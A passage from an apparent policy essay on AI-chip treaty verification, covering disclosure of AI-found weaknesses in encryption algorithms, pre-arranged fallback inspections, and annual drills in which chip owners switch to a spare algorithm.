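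Existing US rules do not go this far. The June order would make contractors' disclosure programmes cover missing encryption and unapproved algorithms, but it does not mention new attacks on approved ones. According to MeriTalk, Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure has called for a formal government-wide process to evaluate and disclose weaknesses that AI finds. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours spread ahead of Anthropic's lattice papers in November. To a rival state, the same confusion could look like an attempt to hide a military advantage.

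Fallback inspections have to be arranged before they are triggered. The treaty could name the sites, keep visas and trained inspectors ready, and allow visits within a week. Inspectors would count chips, read power meters, check sealed copies and repeat selected work while the parties replaced the broken algorithm.

The parties could also rehearse replacing an algorithm. Eurasia Review's *The NSA's Quantum Warning Should Change What The World Buys* (2026) proposes that contracts for long-lived equipment include a duty to change its cryptography, and that this duty be tested and costed. A treaty could similarly require an annual exercise in which owners switch a random sample of chips to the spare algorithm and inspectors record how many fail. If a real replacement missed its deadline, the treaty could require owners to switch off the affected chips, as the 2025 draft treaty already does where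 verification is inadequate.
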